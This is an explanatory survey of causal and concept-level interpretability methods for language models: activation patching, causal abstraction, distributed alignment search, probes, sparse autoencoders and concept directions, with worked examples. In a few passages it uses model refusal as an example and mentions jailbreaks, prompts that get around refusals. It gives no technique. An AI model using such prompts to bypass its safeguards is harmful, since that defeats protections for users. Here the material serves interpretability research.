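# Causal and Concept-Level Interpretability Methods for Large Language Models

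## What do these methods look for inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its developers choose the training procedure, and training sets the billions of numbers inside the model. Interpretability is the effort to find out what those numbers do. Researchers who use causal and concept-level methods try to explain a model's behaviour through variables a person can name, such as the sentiment of a review or the order of two names. They test the explanation by changing something inside the model and observing the output.

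*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why it is useful to look inside a model. When a model declines a user's request, it may be tracking toxicity, or it may be tracking mentions of a demographic group, which it has learned to treat as a sign of toxicity. The two kinds of model would behave identically on many prompts, but the one that tracks toxicity is far more likely to behave well on untested requests.

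### From text to activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token: a list of numbers, often thousands long. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block, made up of several attention heads, brings in information from other token positions. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from layer *l* to the next like this, leaving out some rescaling:

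x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The plus signs show that each block adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They can split it into one contribution per block and change one of them to see what effect it has.

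An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. (Some papers use the word for a single number in that vector.) After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who has the model's weights can read and overwrite every activation, but it is difficult to work out what the activations mean.

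### Why single coordinates resist naming

The obvious place to start is a single coordinate, which researchers call a neuron. Early work found some neurons with clear roles, including neurons in an image generator that controlled whether trees or windows appeared. But many neurons are hard to label. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

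As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this is partly due to the architecture. In the middle of a feed-forward block, the model applies a function to each coordinate separately (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance), so the individual axes matter to the computation. The residual stream has no such step. If the whole space is rotated and the weights are adjusted to match, the model computes the same thing, so nothing pushes a concept to line up with any particular coordinate.

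Another cause may be superposition. The superposition hypothesis holds that models store many more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. This can work because any one text involves only a few of them. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many dimensions are needed. Suppose there are *m* features, at most *k* of them are active at once, and a weighted sum of the coordinates must recover each one with a small error. A number of dimensions that grows as k² log m is enough, and they prove that the minimum is not much lower. Because of the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for a fixed *k*.

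Superposition is therefore possible, but whether trained language models use it is a separate question. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, pointing to a 2024 result in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Concepts, features and causal variables

A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in text, such as past tense, positive sentiment or desperation. Barez and colleagues define concepts more broadly, to include any reusable unit of information in a network, even one that people have no word for. Such units may well exist, and a search that starts from human vocabulary will tend to miss them.

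A feature is a direction or subspace of activation space proposed to represent a concept. A direction is a fixed set of weights over the coordinates, and a subspace combines several directions, as a plane combines two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that researchers use the word "feature" loosely, for neurons, directions, the output of sparse autoencoders and parts of circuits. They define a feature as a subspace and treat whether it means anything as a separate question to test by experiment. Barez and colleagues instead use a definition that requires a feature to be causally relevant to its concept. The geometric definition is safer to work with because it lets a researcher report a feature before anyone has shown that the model uses it.

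A causal variable is part of a proposed explanation of a network, rather than part of the network itself. For example, a competent model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses this task because a simple algorithm can solve it. One candidate algorithm finds the name that occurs twice and answers with the other name. "The name that occurs twice" is a causal variable, and setting it to "Mary" makes the algorithm answer "John". Once someone proposes which feature carries that variable, an experimenter can set that feature in the model to match and check whether the model's answer also changes to "John".

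### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of these methods bet that concepts correspond to directions. In symbols, the linear representation hypothesis says that the activation for a text *x* is a weighted sum:

activation(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_m(x)·a_m

Here z_i(x) is the degree to which the text x has property *i*, and a_i is the direction that represents that property. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The terms for tennis, each of the two players, England and a decisive victory would be nonzero, and almost every other term would be zero.

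The idea is older than today's models. In word vectors from the early 2010s, researchers noticed that "men" minus "women" gave roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen", an example that *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied why this happens. They showed in a simplified mathematical setting that next-token prediction and gradient descent (the standard training procedure) together favour linear representations, and they confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2.

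The formula does not show the difference between linear representation, where features add up to make the activation, and linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can read each feature back out. Garg and colleagues make this distinction and illustrate it with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 3 then has the activation 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). Multiplying this activation by cat's own direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up gives 5 instead of 2, because "happy" contributes 3 to the first coordinate. The weights (1, −1) give the correct cat strength, 5 − 3 = 2.

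The vector that writes a concept can differ from the vector that reads it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the two are different kinds of object. If the scale of one coordinate doubles, the writing vector's entry there must double, while the reading vector's entry must halve. Both are stored as lists of *d* numbers, so they are easy to confuse. They also argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one need not support another.

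The weak version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of only some concepts, has plenty of support. Cases such as the days of the week count against the strong version, that directions are the best description of every concept. Some models arrange the days in a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

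### Probes, interventions, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. High accuracy on text it wasn't trained on shows that the activations contain information about the concept, though the model may not use that information.

An intervention sets part of a model's activations to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. The value might be zero, an average over many texts, or the value the same part had for a different input (an interchange intervention). Adding or setting a feature to change the output is usually called steering.

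A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list *s* of feature strengths, typically 16 to 128 times as long as *x*. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises this loss:

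loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute strengths multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty's weight. The formula doesn't include what features mean, so a person or another language model names them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them.

Different sets of features can reach a similar loss, and SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn different features. The problem of identifiability is whether data and assumptions can ever single out one answer. Peng and colleagues found encouraging evidence of stability across SAE sizes when they trained SAEs on two text-embedding models, which output a vector instead of more text. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. These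 matches make the features look less like accidents of the SAE's size, but they don't show whether either model uses those features in its computation.

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. The components may be attention heads, feed-forward blocks or features. Researchers commonly judge a circuit by whether it recovers the full model's performance on examples of the behaviour.

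### What kind of evidence supports what kind of claim

These tools produce evidence of different strengths. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. They hold that evidence from one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

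To test whether activations are associated with refusal, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused or complied, and checks whether the activations at some layer help to predict the label. If they do, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal, and the correlation would then appear even if this layer had no effect on refusal.

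At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value, lets the model carry on, and compares how often it refuses before and after the change. A difference shows that intervening on this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. It doesn't show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways may produce the same behaviour, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

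A counterfactual question is about one run that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt? A good answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which specifies the variables and how each depends on the others.

Pearl's recipe for this level has three steps: infer the background conditions behind the original run, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Anybody with a neural network's weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a standard rerun performs only the second step. A rerun seems enough for a claim about raw numbers, but a claim about a concept is harder to test. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had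 recognised the harm?" has no clear answer until somebody specifies which activations represent recognising harm and what else should stay the same.

### Two places to start

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between looking for the components that fill a given role and looking for the roles of given components. In the first, top-down approach, researchers propose an algorithm with named variables and look for activations that correspond to each variable. The formal test is causal abstraction, the relation in which interventions on the algorithm and on the network have matching effects. In the second, bottom-up approach, researchers split activations into features or circuits and then try to work out what each one means.

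Working downwards gives a precise prediction, but researchers have to think of the right algorithm. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first supposed that it tracked black and white pieces, but later work found that it tracked "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", labels that swap every turn. Sun and Toneva note that it is hard to write down even one candidate algorithm for a task as open as predicting the next word of any text.

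Working upwards requires no initial guess, but an unsupervised search returns a great many candidates. People or other models must then label them and test whether the network uses them. In both directions, a good match does not prove that the model works as described, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits, according to a 2025 result cited by Sun and Toneva.

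Even a well-tested finding may not hold in new settings. Joshi and colleagues list probes that fail when the kind of text changes, steering that goes wrong outside the setting where researchers developed it, and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt. To support a claim that a model works through a named variable, researchers therefore need to show that the model contains the variable, that the model uses it, and that the finding holds on new inputs.

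## How can a proposed algorithm be tested inside a model?

An early way to test explanations by intervention came from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to work out how a treatment produces its effect. It can locate the parts of a network that an effect passes through, but it doesn't involve a claim about any particular algorithm.

### Causal mediation and activation patching

In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of a language model as mediators, because the input affects each part and each part affects the output.

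They studied gender bias, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-2 models. After "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in this ratio:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they ran the model in two more ways. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it had for "man".

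To study attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six heads their search picked were in layers 4 and 5. They found no such concentration in a randomly initialised model. But these ten heads might carry gender, a stereotype about jobs, or a guess about who the pronoun refers to, and we can't tell which from the size of an indirect effect.

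Vig and colleagues measured an indirect effect with an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms, although some authors also use "patching" for other changes, such as setting activations to zero. The paper shows that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction in which the algorithm is just a chain from input to mediator to output. It treats ablation, which replaces activations with zeros or averages, as another special case. An ablation can show that a model uses a concept, but not how.

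### Two names and one swap

An algorithm with a meaningful variable in the middle makes a sharper prediction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use one for sentences like this:

"Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to"

The algorithm first determines the order of the names. With A as the first name and B as the second, the order is ABAB if A is the giver and ABBA if B is the giver. The algorithm then answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The order here is ABBA, so it answers with the first name, "Juana", which is correct.

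This sentence is the base input. The source input is "Tom and Ann found a coin in the park. Tom gave it to", which has the order ABAB and the answer "Ann". If we run the algorithm on the base but set the order to the source's value, ABAB, it answers with the base's second name, Kristi.

The next step is to make the same swap in the model. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain feature in a middle layer carries the order. The researcher runs the model on the source and records the feature's value, then runs it on the base, replacing the feature's value with the recorded one. If the model still answers "Juana", the swap didn't change the answer. If it answers "Ann", the feature was carrying the source's answer. If it answers "Kristi", as the algorithm predicts, the model must have combined the order from the source with the names from the base, because "Kristi" doesn't appear in the source.

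How much we can learn from a swap depends on the source. The table below uses the same base and gives the predictions of three hypotheses about the feature. The middle hypothesis comes from the John and Mary algorithm, which looks for the repeated name.

| Source sentence | Feature carries the order | Feature carries the repeated name | Feature carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and Ann … Tom gave it to | Kristi | no clear prediction | Ann |
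| Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to | Kristi | Kristi | Kristi |
| Kristi and Juana … Kristi gave it to | Kristi | Juana | Juana |

All three hypotheses predict "Kristi" with the source in the second row, so that answer would do little to help the researcher choose between them. The source in the third row distinguishes the order hypothesis from the other two, even though it uses the same two names as the base.

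Swaps of this kind cannot distinguish between some descriptions of an algorithm. In these sentences, "the order is ABAB", "the giver came first" and "the answer came second" are always true or false together, so a successful test supports all three equally.

The model's wrong answer to the base sentence after the swap is useful evidence that the feature represents the sentence's order. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Here the feature has the value for ABAB in a sentence whose order is ABBA, and "Kristi" is the mistake that this error should cause.

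### When an algorithm abstracts a network

The formal theory treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables and a rule that computes each variable from others. The algorithm's variables include the order of the names. The network's variables are the numbers in its activations, and its rules are the computations its layers perform.

An alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own part of the network and leaves the rest of the network unassigned. It also includes a translation, τ (tau), that turns the values in each part into a value of the matching variable. Many different activations can translate to the same value, such as ABAB. This loss of detail is deliberate, because a high-level explanation is useful when it leaves things out.

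Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the condition for abstraction as an equation. Let N be the network and H the algorithm, and let a subscript show an intervention. H is an abstraction of N if this holds for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation:

τ(N_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

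On the left side, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right side, the researcher translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm. Both sides must give the same answer. In the two-names example, the left side means overwriting the feature and reading the model's answer, and the right side means setting the order to ABAB and getting "Kristi". A single pair of sentences for which the two sides differ is a counterexample.

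Without interventions, the equation would be a much weaker test. The order algorithm and the repeated-name algorithm give the same answer to every ordinary sentence of this form, so accuracy on those sentences can't distinguish them.

The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, but a researcher has to construct it for the variables in between. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do this by running the network and the algorithm on the same input. The feature's value on a sentence then translates to the order's value on that sentence. If two sentences with different orders give the feature the same value, this translation fails, and the algorithm isn't an abstraction of the network under that alignment. The translation is also undefined for feature values that no input produces. If a researcher multiplied the feature by ten, for example, there might be no matching change to the algorithm.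 The tests therefore use values taken from real inputs.

Philosophers faced a similar problem in defining when a physical system carries out a computation. Early accounts required only a suitable mapping between the system's states and those of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such accounts made it trivial to claim that a system carries out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by requiring the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions as well. Their definition also lets a researcher redescribe the system in new variables before looking for the algorithm, and it depends on which redescriptions are acceptable.

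### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation perfectly, so researchers use a score. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (swaps with the predicted answer) / (all swaps)

Suppose a researcher runs 20 swaps in the two-names example. In 10 of them, the base and the source have different orders, so the algorithm predicts that the answer will change. The model gives the predicted answer in 8 of these. In the other 10, the orders are the same, so the algorithm predicts the ordinary answer, and the model gives it every time. The IIA is (8 + 10) / 20 = 90%.

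The 90% IIA makes the result look better than it is, because even a feature with no effect on the answer would score 50%. Swapping such a feature would leave the model's answers unchanged, so the model would fail all 10 of the swaps that should change the answer and pass the other 10. The 90% should therefore be compared with 50%. It also helps to report the swaps that should change the answer separately, and here the model passed 80% of those.

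IIA also depends on the model's ordinary accuracy. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so IIA equals the model's accuracy on the task. A model that often gets the task wrong will usually have a low IIA even if the researcher has found the right feature. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm, but a real experiment tests only a sample of them.

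### Why neurons can be the wrong parts to swap

Early work on causal abstraction matched each variable with its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groups by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues use a very small network to show how this can go wrong. It takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

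h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

An output above zero counts as "true." The output is 0.08 when both inputs are 1 and negative in every other case, so the network is always right. The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°, since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. If the researcher is right, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should change the answer to "true". On the base input, h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and on the source input, h₁ = 0.60. After the swap, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network still answers "false" and the hypothesis fails.

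Rotating the hidden layer back by 20° before the swap makes the first new coordinate equal p and the second equal q. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating this into the original coordinates gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, so the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true". The network did represent p as a separate variable, but spread it over both neurons.

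### Distributed alignment search, step by step

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. For the two-names example, the method works like this:

1. Choose the algorithm and the variable to test, which here is the order of the names. The algorithm can label any pair of base and source sentences with a predicted answer, so it is easy to generate many training pairs.
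2. Choose a layer, a token position and a subspace size *k*, which is the number of coordinates that will carry the variable.
3. Create an orthogonal matrix W with one row and one column for every coordinate of the activation. Multiplying an activation by W rotates or reflects it without stretching it, and multiplying by the transpose, Wᵀ, reverses this.
4. Run the model on both sentences and record the activations h_base and h_source at the chosen place. Compute Wh_base and Wh_source, and replace the first *k* coordinates of Wh_base with those of Wh_source. Multiply the result by Wᵀ, put it into the base run, and let the model finish.
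5. Adjust W by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure IIA on pairs of sentences that played no part in the training.

Step 4 as a formula is:

h_new = Wᵀ(m ∘ Wh_source + (1 − m) ∘ Wh_base)

Here *m* is a list with 1 for each of the first *k* coordinates and 0 for the rest, and ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The quantity that step 5 minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

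loss = −Σ log p(predicted answer | base sentence, h_new)

The sum runs over the training pairs. For the pair about Juana and Tom, the predicted answer is "Kristi", which is the wrong completion of the base sentence. Training therefore optimizes the rotation to make the model produce the error that the algorithm predicts.

The case *k* = 1 shows what W does. Let *w* be its first row. The formula then simplifies to:

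h_new = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base) w

If w·h is −2 for the base and 3 for the source, the swap adds 5w to the base activation. Because W is orthogonal, DAS must use the same vector *w* to read the order and to write it, even though the vectors for reading and writing a concept can differ in principle.

The swap leaves the remaining coordinates at their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these coordinates as holding activity that is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This description fits when the algorithm's variables account for everything relevant at the chosen layer. If the order is the only variable under test, the other coordinates may still affect the model's behaviour, for example by carrying the names Juana and Kristi.

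### What the first searches found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that they had trained to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for this algorithm, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does the whole comparison at the end, stayed near 50% in that layer. These scores are the best of three runs on training data, so they are better evidence that a good alignment exists than of how well it generalises.

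The second experiment used BERT, an older Google language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of the implication, because people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS again reached 100% IIA, in layer 9.

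The researchers then learned a second rotation to test whether the feature for word implication would split into two parts, one for each word's identity. It did, with an IIA of up to 98%. So the feature that seemed to encode the relation between "taxi" and "car" was close to a record of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same test on the first network gave an IIA of about 50%, which suggests that its feature encoded the result of the comparison rather than the identities of the objects.

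Given the BERT result, a perfect score does not prove that a feature stores the outcome of a comparison. In the two-names example, the feature might hold the first name and the giver's name and leave the comparison to a later layer. Swapping in "Tom, Tom" from the source would then lead the later layer to compute that the giver came first, and the model would answer "Kristi", just as the order algorithm predicts. To rule this out, a researcher has to test whether the feature splits further into separate representations of the two names.

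Sutter and colleagues ran the two-names test on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. When they used an orthogonal matrix at a middle layer, the 410-million-parameter model reached near-perfect IIA only once it was fully trained. During training, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task, as one would expect if the model acquired the order variable as it learned to solve the task.

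### Scaling up to Alpaca

In DAS, the researcher has to choose the subspace size, so finding the best size for an activation with 1,024 coordinates could in principle take 1,024 separate searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each coordinate starts with a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its value comes from the source. During training, the weights move towards 0 or 1, and the coordinates that end at 1 form the subspace.

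Researchers had used causal abstraction only on small models fine-tuned for particular tasks before they applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was in the range. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, the right answer is "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50. Alpaca answered 85% of these prompts correctly.

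Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. They also measured the IIA of a random rotation as a baseline.

| Algorithm | Variable to swap | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.85 or more |
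| Midpoint distance | The middle of the range | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| Range identity | The two limits as a single unit | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

The boundary-checking algorithms did as well as Alpaca's own accuracy would normally allow, so Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca solves the task by checking the boundaries. The alignment also held when they changed the inputs and the instructions.

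Two of the four algorithms passed, but they don't conflict. The left-boundary algorithm is the two-boundary algorithm with the upper check moved into the final step, so both can describe the same network at different levels of detail. The algorithms that failed scored 0.72, about halfway between the random baseline and Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. A researcher who had thought only of the midpoint algorithm might have taken that score as partial support for it. Testing several rival algorithms makes this mistake less likely.

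### What the researcher has to supply

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this top-down approach "what-then-where". DAS automates part of the search for the location, but the researcher still has to provide a lot.

Proposing a hypothesis is the hardest step to automate, and Sun and Toneva call it "highly ad hoc". A failed test is difficult to interpret because the algorithm may be wrong, or gradient descent may have settled on a poor rotation. To reduce the second risk, Wu and colleagues ran each search from three starting points and kept the best result. One response to imperfect hypotheses is to combine several simple algorithms, so that each can account for different inputs.

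The researcher also has to choose the counterfactual inputs, the pairs of base and source sentences. These pairs need to distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals and stay within the range where the model can do the task. Wu and colleagues used only price ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider ones. Their IIA therefore describes Alpaca only on those prompts.

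Researchers must also choose where in the model to search. An orthogonal matrix for one Alpaca activation has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, so searching everywhere at once takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues tried 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers and the tokens from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. In BERT, Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked only at the token that feeds the final classification, so they would have missed a variable held at another token. HyperDAS, a variant from 2025, reduces this burden by training a second network to choose the token positions and the subspace from a description of the concept.

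The result also depends on a less visible choice, the kind of alignment map. DAS normally uses an orthogonal matrix, which builds in the assumption that the variable occupies a linear subspace. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed anything more complicated. The restriction also makes a high score stronger evidence that the model implements the algorithm, because Sutter and colleagues found that flexible non-linear maps could reach 100% IIA on the two-names task even in language models with random weights.

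DAS holds the network fixed and learns the alignment. Researchers can also use the same loss to train the network to match a fixed alignment, which is called interchange intervention training.

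## How is a concept found as a direction, and does the model use it?

DAS needs an algorithm to test, but researchers often don't have one for concepts such as toxicity or refusal. Instead, they have a set of texts with the concept and a set without it. A direction in activation space that separates the two sets is usually easy to find, but it is harder to establish what that direction responds to and whether the model uses it.

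### From labelled texts to a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference of means. A researcher runs the model on both groups of texts, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Each text then has a score, v·h, where *h* is its activation.

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates and the texts are restaurant reviews. The first coordinate is 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it. The second does the same for the food. A researcher who wants a direction for service collects ten reviews of each kind, but most diners who liked the service also liked the food:

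| Number of reviews | Service | Food | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | good | good | (1, 1) | 1.8 |
| 1 | good | bad | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| 1 | bad | good | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 9 | bad | bad | (0, 0) | 0 |

The mean is (1, 0.9) for good service and (0, 0.1) for bad service, so their difference is v = (1, 0.8). The correct direction for service is (1, 0), and the 0.8 comes from the choice of reviews. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the means would be (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), and v would be (1, 0).

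A logistic probe instead looks for the weights that best predict the label:

p(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as likely as possible, and *w* is used as the direction. On these 20 reviews, the direction would approach (1, 0) with no penalty on large weights, because the first coordinate is enough to separate the groups. With a heavy penalty, it would be close to the difference of means. Real activations are noisy, so knowing about the food helps to guess the service, and even a lightly penalised probe will give the food some weight.

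Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image classifiers, are an early version of the same idea. They trained a linear classifier to tell images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary. They then measured how often a small step along this vector would raise the score for a class such as "zebra":

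concept score = (zebra images for which the step raises the zebra score) / (all zebra images)

This score depends on how the classifier responds to the direction, whereas a probe's accuracy depends only on how well the direction separates the examples.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for part-of-speech probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained a second probe to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the second probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They called the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity.

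On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real tags was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0), possibly because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

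Two papers criticise the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that control tasks are unlike natural language because a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probe read a randomly initialised model, so the control partly measures the model as well as the probe. Selectivity is still in use. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models.

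### Probes that respond to something else

A selective probe can still respond to the wrong property. In the restaurant example, the direction (1, 0.8) gives every review with good service a score of at least 1.0 and every review with bad service a score of at most 0.8. Its AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept outscores a random text without it, is therefore 1, the same as for (1, 0). But changing only the food moves the score by 0.8, almost as much as changing the service.

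Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured this problem in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of four settings paired a concept with a "nuisance", a different property that may be correlated with it. Klein trained 70 ordinary probes per setting, using several recipes at seven depths, and varied how often the concept and the nuisance agreed in the training texts. Edited versions of the test texts then changed the nuisance alone. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. Klein kept only the edits that two language models judged to leave the concept unchanged. The measure was:

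nuisance sensitivity = (average score change after the edit) / (average score gap between texts with and without the concept)

It is 0.8 for the direction (1, 0.8) and 0 for (1, 0). The table gives the range among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, when the concept and the nuisance agreed in 90% of training texts.

| Concept | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
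| Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For one of the equally accurate probes, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the service score 83% of the way to the other class. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its sensitivity to nuisance changes like this one, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

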